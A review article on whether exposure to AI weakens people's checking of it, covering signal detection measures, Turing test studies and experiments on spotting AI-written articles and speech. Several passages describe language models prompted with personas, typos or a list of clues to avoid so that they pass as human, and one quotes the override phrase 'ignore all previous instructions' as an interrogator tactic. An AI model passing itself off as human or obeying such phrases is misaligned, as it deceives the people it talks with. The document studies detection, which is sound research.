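# How exposure to AI changes people's habits of checking it

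## Two things to check, and how a decline would show

People who deal with AI systems may need to check two things. The first is whether they are dealing with a machine at all, since programs now write messages, hold conversations and make pictures that pass for human work. The second is whether what a machine has told them is right, since the same programs make mistakes in fluent, confident prose. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked whether people check less as they get used to such systems. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as checking and how it is measured.

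Identity checking means trying to find out whether the other party, or the author of a message, is a person or a machine. For example, someone selling a bicycle online may get polite, quick and slightly generic messages from a stranger and wonder whether a person is typing them. The seller might find out by asking an odd question, looking at the account's history or requesting a phone call.

Output checking means testing whether what an AI system says or does is correct before relying on it. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer misleading information, though the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 2026). The chatbot's answer was unremarkable, and the correct page would have exposed the error only to a customer who thought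 to look for it.

People can succeed at one kind of check and fail at the other. A customer may know they are talking to a chatbot and still accept a wrong answer from it. The bicycle seller may mistake a bot for a person but still insist on seeing the money first. Disclosure rules mostly help with identity. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires firms to tell users when they are dealing with an AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable, but that content can still be false.

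### Ability and habit

Detection ability is how well a person can spot an AI when they try, and the habit of checking is how often they try without being prompted. A seller might be able to identify a bot with three questions but never think to ask any, while another might question every buyer and learn nothing from the replies. Exposure to AI could strengthen one while weakening the other. For example, months of chatbot use might teach someone a chatbot's verbal tics but remove any inclination to watch for them.

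In many studies, researchers cannot distinguish the two. Blanchard and colleagues split the process into skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). They divided verification further because a person can check an answer and still miss an error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly. The final decision looks the same whether a user trusted a wrong answer blindly, doubted it but was too busy to check, or checked it and found nothing wrong.

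Laboratory tests have a different limitation, because they prompt people to check and so can't show whether they would do it unprompted. *Email fraud*, a study of who falls for phishing, asked participants to judge whether emails were legitimate, and acknowledges that this method may inflate detection rates. Few people read their everyday email with that question in mind. The Turing test has the same limitation, because the interrogator knows that a machine may be present and is trying to tell it from a person. Someone could score well on it and still never wonder in daily life whether they are dealing with a machine.

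### Measuring a checker

Signal detection theory can describe what happens once a person checks an AI's output. Statisticians and perception researchers developed its modern form in the early 1950s, and it applies whenever someone must tell two kinds of case apart using imperfect evidence.

Someone checking a chatbot's answers, some right and some wrong, gets an impression of how wrong each one seems. Wrong answers seem more wrong on average, but some correct answers look suspicious and some errors look fine. On a scale from "seems fine" to "seems wrong", the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for wrong answers further to the right. The checker picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and raises an alarm whenever an impression exceeds it.

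Four results are possible. An alarm on a wrong answer is a hit, and silence on a wrong answer is a miss. An alarm on a correct answer is a false alarm, and silence on it is a correct rejection. Two proportions carry all the information. H, the catch rate, is the share of wrong answers that draw an alarm, and F, the false alarm rate, is the share of correct answers that do. From these come the two measures:

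d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves. When d' is 0, the checker cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion measure, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the checker wants more evidence before raising an alarm, and so raises fewer. Stanislaw and Todorov note in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of a positive value.

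Suppose the checker starts with H = 0.80 and F = 0.20. Then z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.84, which gives d' = 1.68 and c = 0. Some months later, the same checker has H = 0.50 and F = 0.05, so z(H) is 0 and z(F) is −1.64, which gives d' = 1.64 and c = 0.82. The catch rate has dropped by 30 points because the checker has become much less inclined to object, though they can still tell good answers from bad nearly as well as before.

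The share of correct verdicts would hide this. If half the answers are wrong, that share falls from 80% to 72.5%, which looks like a modest loss of skill. If only one answer in twenty is wrong, it rises from 80% to about 93%, because the checker now wrongly flags fewer good answers. Wixted (2026) makes the general point in *Signal Detection Theory* that every measure of accuracy, including percent correct, implies a theory of how people decide.

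The right remedy for a decline depends on whether sensitivity or response bias has changed. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias. Remedies for that change would fail if the inspectors had instead lost sensitivity. Likewise, training in how to spot errors would do little for the checker above, who can already spot them.

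### Where the measures mislead

A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI-generated images, while human observers caught 84.7%. But the model also labeled 68.2% of the real photographs as AI, compared with 14.3% for the humans. A test using only fakes would have wrongly made the model look like the better judge. Any study of checking therefore needs both right and wrong answers, or both people and machines if the task is to tell them apart.

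The same scheme works for identity checking if machines count as the signal. H is then the share of machines that a person calls machines, and F is the share of humans that the person calls machines. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) scored judgements of teammates this way. Participants could also answer "not sure", and the analysis left those answers out of d'. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but a shift from "AI" to "not sure" over time would show up only in a separate count of those answers.

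Very low false alarm rates can make a checker who has only become stricter seem to have lost ability. Suppose a checker starts with H = 0.80 and F = 0.02, which gives a d' of 2.90, then becomes stricter with no loss of ability, so that H falls to 0.50 and F to 0.002. A test with twenty correct answers will most likely record no false alarms either time. Because z(0) is infinite, researchers replace the zero with a small number, commonly half an alarm divided by the number of correct answers, which here is 0.025. The measured d' then falls from 2.80 to 1.96, a drop of nearly a third, even though the checker's ability hasn't changed. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes this floor effect as a major limitation of research on long watches, where observers seldom raise false alarms. Researchers can fix the problem by using more cases or harder ones.

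The formulas also assume that the checker looked. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research on watch-keeping, Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out that an observer who stops attending for a while produces neither hits nor false alarms. In the data, this is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. The bottom row of the table shows how large the effect can be, using a checker who keeps the original ability and criterion on every answer read, but reads only six in ten and accepts the rest.

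| Checker | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Lower sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Reads six answers in ten | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.61 |

This last checker's problem is one of habit, but it looks like one of ability in the numbers. To tell the two apart, a study has to record whether the person checked, by opening the source, revising the answer or asking the stranger a question. Researchers can then calculate d' for the cases the person examined and report separately how many there were.

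### When less checking is reasonable

A stricter criterion is not always a mistake. An alarm is worth raising when the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the cost of missing an error, exceeds the chance that it is right, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, and the two curves are normal and equally wide, the best criterion is

c = ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ] / d'

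This rearranges a formula that *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of attention in monkeys, takes from early work on signal detection. When half the answers are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the best c is 0. When one in twenty is wrong and d' is 1.68, the best c rises to 1.75, and a checker who adopts it will catch only about 18% of the errors. If a missed error is instead nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the best c returns to 0.

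A falling catch rate does not by itself show that people have become careless. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant. How much monitoring is warranted depends on how often the system fails and how much harm the failures cause, so a study that reports only a drop in checking has not shown complacency.

### Kinds of exposure

"Exposure to AI" covers at least four experiences, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

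Practice at detection means judging examples and, ideally, learning the answers. It is the kind most likely to raise d', though it can also shift the criterion (c). *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) showed participants 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones during training. People might start calling everything fake after seeing so many fakes, so the study measured both d' and c before and after training.

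General use means asking chatbots for recipes, code or advice, and reading whatever turns up online. It makes people familiar with AI but gives them little feedback. Someone who never learns that a bot wrote a restaurant review cannot learn from having believed it. Different kinds of general use may also have different effects. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) suggests that frequent conversation with language models may help people recognise the models' usual phrasing, whereas reading a mixture of human and machine text online may make the machine text seem more human.

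A run of correct outputs teaches a checker that errors are rare. By the formula above, that alone should make a sensible checker require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. People do shift this way in simple perceptual tasks. In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, participants had to detect faces and houses, and c averaged 0.15 when a quarter of the images contained a target and −0.13 when three quarters did. A long run without errors also gives the checker no chance to see what this system's errors look like, so the ability to spot them might decline along with the habit of checking.

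Time within a session, meaning the minutes or hours spent on a task, may tire or bore a checker whatever the quality of the outputs, and its effects may vanish after a night's sleep. The effects of months of general use presumably would not, which is one reason not to treat an hour in the laboratory as a small-scale version of a year at the office.

### Three ways to look for a decline

The quickest design follows people through a single session and compares their early checks with their late ones. The experimenter can plant errors in the work and so knows exactly what there was to catch. The main confound is fatigue. Performance on tasks that demand sustained attention typically gets worse with time, and researchers still disagree about why, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek write in *Advances in vigilance research* (2026). A lower catch rate late in the session might therefore be unrelated to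 trust in the machine. To separate the two, an experiment can give two groups equally long sessions, one with a more reliable system than the other. If both groups start alike and face the same planted errors at the end, tiredness alone should affect them about equally, and a difference in their catch rates suggests that the run of correct outputs affected their checking.

Comparisons of heavy and light users can reach far more people and capture years of experience at once, but they suffer from self-selection. People who dislike checking may use chatbots more to avoid it, in which case the lax habit came before the heavy use. The bias can also run the other way if heavy users are often specialists who recognise a bad answer at a glance. Heavy users may also ask easier questions. Statistical adjustment for age, education or expertise helps only with the traits the researchers measured. Randomly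 assigning people to use a system or go without it would remove the problem, but this is hard to keep up for long when the tools are everywhere.

Studies that follow the same people for months address the question most directly, because they compare each person with his or her earlier self. But the models also improve during those months. If a chatbot gave a wrong answer one time in ten in January and one time in fifty in June, a user who checks less in June may be responding sensibly to a better product. Newer systems may also write more like people, so d' for identity checking could fall even if the observer's ability hasn't changed. Researchers can hold the model fixed, or reuse the same stored conversations and planted errors in every round. They can also recruit new users in June and compare them with those who started in January. Both groups then face the same model, so any remaining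 difference is more plausibly due to the months of use, provided that the late joiners resemble the early ones.

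## Telling people from machines when asked to look

The best-known way to study whether people can tell humans from machines is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden partners, called witnesses, and tries to work out which are human. Most researchers use the test to evaluate a machine, but it also measures how well the interrogator can detect one. Several recent studies recorded how many games each interrogator had played and how often they used chatbots, which gives some idea of whether exposure makes people better or worse at detection when they have been told to look.

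### One witness or two

In the two-party version of the test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and then judges whether it is human or machine. The score depends partly on how readily the interrogator answers "machine", so researchers need to report accuracy separately for human and machine witnesses.

In Turing's original version of the test, an interrogator talks to one human and one machine at the same time and has to pick out the human. A general suspicion of machines doesn't help, because every game includes exactly one. Someone who guesses will be right half the time, and a machine passes if interrogators pick it as the human about as often as they pick the person.

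The three-party version should be harder for a machine to pass, because the interrogator can compare the machine with a real person instead of a vague idea of how people talk. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, note that interrogators in earlier three-party tests picked out older language models more than 90% of the time. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, compared the two formats using the same small model (Meta's Llama 3.2 1B). The model was recognised as a machine by 68% of 41 participants in a two-minute chat with one partner, and by 93% of 29 participants in a five-minute test with two partners. When the researchers instructed the model to make typos, be sarcastic and change its mind now and then, the figures were 44% in the two-minute chat and 71% in the five-minute test.

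Besides having a second partner, participants in the two-partner test had more time, had to pass a quiz on the instructions and earned a bonus for a correct answer. The single chats never included a human, so they give a catch rate but no false alarm rate. Still, the set-up alone produced gaps of around 25 points, so comparing scores from different formats across years can't show whether people are getting worse at this.

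### Practice in a public test

The largest body of evidence on practice comes from a two-party test that anyone could play online. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), 1,979 people recruited through social media completed 6,845 games of up to five minutes each. The machines were mostly versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 with different prompts (written instructions on how to behave). The most successful prompt, called Dragon, described a sassy young person with poor spelling who was only there for fun. Interrogators judged Dragon to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real humans.

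Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730 of the games. In most of the games they excluded, the player had faced a machine three times running, often because no other humans were online. Players had told the researchers that such streaks led them to assume the next witness was a machine too. Exposure had changed their expectations in a small way, which would have made any measure of skill less reliable.

In the games that remained, accuracy rose with the number of games a person had played (z = 7.4, where a test statistic above about 2 conventionally counts as significant). More experienced players were better at recognising both machines (z = 7.2) and humans (z = 2.5), so a growing tendency to answer "machine" can't explain the result. That tendency would have raised overall accuracy, because five in six witnesses were machines, but it would have made players worse at recognising humans.

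It is less clear whether the experience made them better. Of the participants, 47% played once and 88% played fewer than four games, so the later games came from a minority who kept going. These people may have been good from the start, or may have kept playing because they were winning.

The mix of AI witnesses also changed over time, because Jones and Bergen released them in batches and a program favored the ones that had been fooling people. This did not necessarily make later games harder. Dragon, the hardest witness to catch, appeared in 709 players' first games and only 146 later ones, perhaps because its release coincided with an influx of new players. The prompt code-named November, which was much easier to catch, appeared more often in later games than in first ones. Subtracting first games from the published totals gives a rough idea of how each witness did against more experienced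 players.

| Witness | Judged human in first games | Judged human in later games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Dragon prompt | 51% of 709 | about 43% of 146 |
| GPT-4, November prompt | 43% of 87 | about 28% of 359 |
| ELIZA (a 1960s chatbot) | 15% of 39 | about 24% of 132 |
| Real humans | 63% of 308 | about 68% of 485 |

For Dragon and November together, accuracy rose from 50% in first games to about 68% in later ones. If accuracy against each prompt had stayed at its first-game level, the shift toward easier opponents would have raised the combined figure only to about 55%. So easier opponents account for perhaps 5 of the 18 points, at least for these two prompts. The other 13 are due to practice, weaker players dropping out, or both. But more experienced players did worse against ELIZA, though the numbers are small.

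A cleaner study would follow only people who played about ten games, and compare their first few games with their last few against the same witnesses. The 2023 data are still evidence against the idea that repeated contact with humanlike machines makes people worse at spotting them. If anything, players improved over these few games.

Jones and Bergen asked players how often they talked to chatbots and how much they knew about language models. Those who said they knew more were somewhat more accurate (z = 2.6), but those who used chatbots more were not.

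### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen then ran Turing's original version of the test under much tighter control. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a paid research website. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators chatted with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The analysis covered 1,023 rounds, with a median length of eight messages.

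The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based program that a competent interrogator should catch. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played with two different prompts. The first told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it recent news and other useful background. The second added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine, rather than the real person, as the human.

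| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human 73% of the time. Interrogators who could see no difference between the witnesses would have chosen it half the time, so these interrogators did notice a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which a machine may fit better than a real person does. They wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well as the machine if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

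The undergraduates did better than the Prolific group against every machine. They were talking to fellow students, so they could ask about campus life and current slang. But shared background can't fully explain their lead, since they were more accurate with nearly every kind of question.

### Did practice help?

In the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each interrogator played only four games, faced a different machine in each, and received no feedback between rounds, so they had little chance to improve with practice. Jones and Bergen nevertheless report that Prolific interrogators became more accurate as they played more games (p = 0.03), though they found no significant effect among undergraduates.

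This is weak evidence because the researchers compared accuracy with at least nine characteristics in each of the two groups, including age, education, gender and feelings about AI. With about eighteen comparisons, about one would reach p < 0.05 by chance on average. The evidence is better than the 2023 result in one respect, which is that every interrogator met one machine from each of the same four categories, so practised interrogators weren't simply facing easier opponents.

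The preprint also has a more specific test of learning. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were given the same persona prompt, so each interrogator met two machines posing as the same slangy introvert. Someone who had learned to recognise the character should have done better the second time, but Jones and Bergen found no improvement. Interrogators got no feedback, though, so one who had taken the first machine for a human had no reason to become suspicious of the second.

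Rahimov and colleagues describe this study differently, writing that it showed the ability to detect the AI decreasing over time. They call this counterintuitive and take it as a sign that the test was badly designed. If their description were right, the study would be some of the most direct evidence that exposure harms detection. But the preprint, which is the version they cite, reports the opposite for the Prolific group. The main text of the PNAS version reports a significant effect of the number of games in that group and none among the undergraduates, but doesn't give the effect's direction. Nothing in it contradicts the preprint.

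The results don't support the claim even if "over time" refers to the length of a conversation. In the five-minute games, accuracy was slightly higher overall in longer conversations, though this could easily have been chance (p = 0.17). Accuracy rose with length for LLaMa and fell only for ELIZA.

Rahimov and colleagues reasonably worry that, over repeated rounds, an interrogator who catches one machine may expect the next to behave the same way and so be more easily fooled if it doesn't. This could happen in any study that mixes several machines, and it would make practice look less useful than it is against a single machine.

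### More time to ask

Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute experiment with 15-minute conversations that nobody could end early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. In 396 games with 205 new Prolific participants, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's rate was only just significantly above 50% after correction for multiple tests.

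The gap between the 59% and the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved in the shorter Prolific games could reflect the change of model as well as the extra time. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison because it had the same persona and the same source of participants both times. Its share fell from 65% in the shorter games to 56% in the longer ones, but a difference of that size between samples of about 150 games could be chance. Within the long games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

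In both five-minute studies, the frequency of chatbot use again had no consistent effect on how accurately participants told people from machines. Neither did knowledge of language models, which had been an advantage earlier. In the 15-minute study, no demographic or experience variable predicted accuracy.

### Learning from transcripts

Most people who come across a bot online only read its posts or its exchanges with somebody else, and never question it themselves. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests*. They took 500 transcripts from the 2023 public test, half with human witnesses and half with machines, and asked 109 undergraduates to read a random 50 each and judge whether each witness was human. The students were right 48.6% of the time, whereas the original interrogators had been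 right in 64.8% of the same games. The students correctly identified the best GPT-4 witness as a machine only 22% of the time, compared with 85% for ELIZA.

Even so, the students improved over time (z = 2.05, p = 0.041), although they never found out whether they were right. They may have learned from repetition. The same AI witnesses kept appearing in the transcripts, so a reader could notice that several supposedly different people had the same peculiar manner. Many students said they first took formal language and good grammar as signs of a machine, and later looked for forced slang, excessive informality and inconsistent grammar instead. That change made sense for these particular machines, which had been prompted to write casually.

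A replication in 2025 found no such improvement. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, gave 50 undergraduates 50 transcripts each from conversations with GPT-4o and ELIZA. The readers were right 60% of the time, close to the 64% of the original interrogators, who came from the same student population. Their accuracy did not rise from the first transcript to the last, and experience with language models made no difference. The 2024 effect was only just significant, so it may have been a fluke. Readers may also have had less to notice in the newer machines' transcripts. The 2025 study had fewer than half as many participants, which would make a small effect easier to miss.

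People clearly got better at detection with practice in the uncontrolled public test, but improved only slightly or not at all in the controlled ones. None of these experiments shows people getting significantly worse with practice.

### People who know the machines well

Two other studies found large differences between people with more and less experience of AI. For one of them, *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded spoken conversations with nine AI systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They put these into an online game, along with scripts read by synthetic voices and conversations between humans. Players listened to a dialogue of 20 to 60 seconds and said whether the second speaker was human. By September 2025, the researchers had 2,968 judgements from 397 people.

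Players who rated themselves most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Li and colleagues conclude that detection depends more on experience than on demographics, and that the test may become harder for machines to pass as the public becomes more familiar with AI.

Players more familiar with AI may have scored higher because they were better at hearing the difference, or just because they were readier to answer "machine". About two-thirds of the judgements concerned machines or synthetic voices, so a player who always answered "machine" would have scored roughly 67%, better than the least familiar group. Separate accuracy figures for human and machine speakers, within each familiarity group, would distinguish the two explanations. Younger players also did better than older ones, so age could account for some of the gap between familiarity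 groups if younger players knew more about AI.

The systems in this study were also much easier to detect than the personas in the text tests. None passed as human in more than 31% of judgements in either English or Chinese. Their speech was coherent enough, but its rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they seldom hesitated, said "um" or audibly breathed. Listeners who have spent time with voice assistants may well recognise these patterns.

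Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half, given the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers labeled each article as human or AI, marked the passages that influenced their decision, and wrote a paragraph explaining it. They received no training or feedback.

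Four of the readers either didn't use language models or used them only for things other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance. They were still confident, rating their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The other five regularly used language models for writing work such as editing and copywriting. On the same articles, they caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Their d', a measure of how well they could tell the two kinds of article apart, was roughly 3.2, compared with 0.1 for the first group. The five frequent users judged 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong on one.

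There were only nine of these people, however, and nobody assigned them to use language models. The researchers began with five readers of varied backgrounds, found that one was almost perfect, and then recruited four more with backgrounds similar to that reader's. People who edit text for a living may have been good at noticing style before ChatGPT existed. Researchers would need to compare them with editors who avoid AI to separate the effect of using the models from the effect of the job.

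If exposure contributed to this result, differences in how people use AI may help explain why frequent chatbot users showed no advantage in the Turing tests. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes reads for content, while an editor who spends the day fixing a model's prose has to notice its patterns. An article of several hundred words also contains far more evidence than four or five short chat messages. And most of the articles came from models writing in their ordinary style, whereas the most convincing chat witnesses had instructions to write like someone else.

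### How people learn cues

Both the successes and the failures make sense if people detect AI text by cues they pick up from examples. A reader notices that some feature keeps recurring in AI text and from then on treats it as a sign of AI. Feedback speeds this up and corrects mistakes, but the frequent users show that people can learn without a teacher. They already know when a chatbot wrote the text they are editing, so each session gives them more correctly labeled examples.

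The frequent users among the freelancers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and punctuation in 25%. They had learned to recognise particular words that the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The light users also looked at vocabulary, but they took any fancy word as a sign of AI. They expected humans to write more grammatically than machines, but the human articles contained more errors. They also attributed neutral prose to machines, so they mistook a good deal of ordinary journalism for AI writing.

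Different people learn different cues. One frequent user noticed recurring names. Nearly two-thirds of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone called Emily or Sarah. Another user checked whether quotations sounded like things people would say. This variety is one reason the majority vote was accurate, since an article that lacked one reader's preferred cue was likely to contain another's.

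Asking good questions is also a skill, and interrogators in the three-party test mostly asked poor ones. In 61% of games they made small talk about topics such as daily activities or work, and only 12% of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning. They did best when they said something bizarre, or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a language model drop its role. Few tried either. These tricks may work, or the people who know them may just be good at the game in other ways.

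### How cues fail

A cue works only as long as machines keep producing it, and the simplest way to remove one is to tell the model to avoid it. Adding instructions about personality and style raised the share of three-party tests in which GPT-4.5 was judged human from 36% to 73%. In the 2025 transcript study, readers judged GPT-4o to be human 30% of the time when its prompt told it only to convince the interrogator, 64% when it was sarcastic and moody, and 84% when it wrote informally and made spelling mistakes.

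Real people don't always give the cues that others expect of them, which can make them harder to tell from machines. In the 2023 test, interrogators often cited slang and abbreviations as their reason for thinking a machine was human, but rarely gave that reason for actual humans. They knew that chatbots write neatly and politely by default, but wrongly took informal writing as a sign of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen explains that the persona models won by making the mistakes a human would, rather than by displaying knowledge.

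Interrogators made a similar error with ELIZA. The program is more than half a century old and does little except turn the user's statements back into questions, yet interrogators in the three-party test took it for the human 23% of the time. Some said the witness was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. They seem to have expected a machine to behave like a modern assistant, and ELIZA didn't. This could also be why the more experienced players in the 2023 test did worse against ELIZA, although with so few games this is only a guess.

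New models can also make a cue useless, even when no one is trying to deceive readers. Russell and colleagues gave their five frequent users 60 articles at a time and changed the source of the AI articles with each batch. The AI articles came first from GPT-4o, then from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then from GPT-4o with its text paraphrased, and then from o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model that none of the readers had encountered before. For the last batch, the researchers asked the readers which clues they used, compiled the answers into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that someone following the guidebook would not detect. The table shows the percentage of AI articles that each reader caught.

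| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro avoiding known clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 86.7 | 100 | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

Reader 3 was among the best at this task on the Claude batch, but among the worst a few dozen articles later. The reader's explanations show a growing tendency to treat contractions, slang and casual words like "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of them. The reader mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the Claude and paraphrased batches, two-thirds of those for o1-pro, and 83% of those for the final batch. The reader got no feedback that would have revealed the mistake, and kept accepting nearly everything as human.

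Reader 2 had a milder version of the same problem. This reader relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and had never used Claude, which overuses different ones. On the Claude articles, the reader's catch rate fell to 80% and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 30%. Three other readers had no experience of Claude either, but each caught at least 93% of its articles. Experience with one model evidently helps readers recognize another's writing if they have learned broader patterns of structure and tone as well as particular words.

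The last column is perhaps the most encouraging part of the study. Four of the five readers usually recognized o1-pro's articles as machine-written, even when the model had a written list of the clues to avoid. They found the task harder, though, and gave the lowest confidence rating in 15% of their judgements. The majority vote was still right about all 60 articles, but it hid the collapse in Reader 3's accuracy. An ordinary person reading the news doesn't have four experts to outvote a wrong guess.

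Cues can also mislead when they appear in human writing. When the frequent users mistook human writing for AI writing, almost a third of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". If people pick up such words from chatbots, as seems likely, these mistakes will become more common even if the models stay the same.

Questions that help people tell humans from machines may quickly become less useful, as a comparison of the 2023 and later tests suggests. In 2023, asking a witness about human experiences was among the strategies associated with the highest accuracy. In the later three-party games, it was among the least effective, along with asking about the weather. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind, so they can easily describe such things. The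 participants and the format also changed between the studies, so better models may not be the only cause.

### Can training keep up?

People can improve with deliberate practice. According to Penn Engineering, a very large study by computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch's group showed that people can learn to tell machine-generated text from human writing. The training of intelligence analysts mentioned in the previous section applies the same idea to pictures, showing people many examples.

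It is less clear how much of that skill would carry over to a different model. People trained on the output of one generation of models learn a mixture of cues and can't know which will last. Looking for the word "testament", for example, is easy to teach but soon stops working. Reader 4 in the article study looked at an article's flow and whether its details had a purpose, and this worked well across all five batches. That kind of judgement presumably takes longer to learn, and a short course may not be able to teach it.

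The experiments on conversation give little evidence of how long any gains last. The three-party and transcript studies measured improvement only within one set of games or transcripts, and gave participants no feedback. Jones and Bergen propose letting interrogators practise with feedback and teaching them the strategies associated with high accuracy, such as trying to make a model break its role. To test durability, researchers could bring people back after some months and give them two sets of witnesses, one using the original models and one using newer ones. Poor scores on both would suggest that people had forgotten what they learned. Poor scores on only the newer models would mean that they remembered it but it no longer applied.

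That distinction matters in practice because the models in these studies quickly became outdated. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the 15-minute replication and has since replaced GPT-5, the newest model in any of the text conversations described here. Newer versions have also replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro and the leading speech systems of 2025. The 73% and the single error in 300 articles both measure how well people did against models that few of them would now encounter.

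## Whether people think to ask if the other party is a machine

Researchers running a detection experiment tell participants that they may be dealing with a machine, but someone who gets a message from a landlord, a job applicant or a match on a dating app has to think of that possibility unprompted.

### The truth default

The best-known explanation of why people seldom wonder whether they are dealing with a machine comes from research on lying. In *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people presume others are honest, usually without considering the possibility of a lie.

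Something has to break this default. Levine's list of triggers includes an apparent motive to deceive, a dishonest manner, a story that contradicts itself, a conflict with known facts, and a warning from a third party. A strong enough trigger makes the listener suspicious, and they look for evidence. It takes more evidence to conclude that the other person is lying than to become suspicious. If that evidence doesn't turn up, the listener eventually goes back to believing the other person.

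In experiments by David Clare that Levine describes, participants heard true and false statements and wrote down what they were thinking. When nobody had mentioned honesty beforehand, fewer than 5% wrote anything about whether the speaker was truthful. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives an example closer to hidden machines, saying that psychologists often plant assistants who pose as fellow participants and that real participants almost never suspect them. He puts the detection rate near zero, though this is an experienced researcher's impression and not a measurement. When experimenters ask people to sort truths from lies, the average is 54%.

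Levine recounts on his web page *Truth Default Theory* that he first thought this readiness to believe was lazy thinking, but later decided it was useful. His argument depends on how common lies are. Suppose 2 messages in 100 are lies. Someone who believes everything is right 98% of the time. Someone who scrutinises every message, and correctly judges 60% of the honest ones and 48% of the lies, is right about 60% of the time, because they catch one of the two lies but wrongly doubt 39 honest messages. If half the messages were lies, the scrutiniser would do slightly better than the believer, at 54% to 50%.

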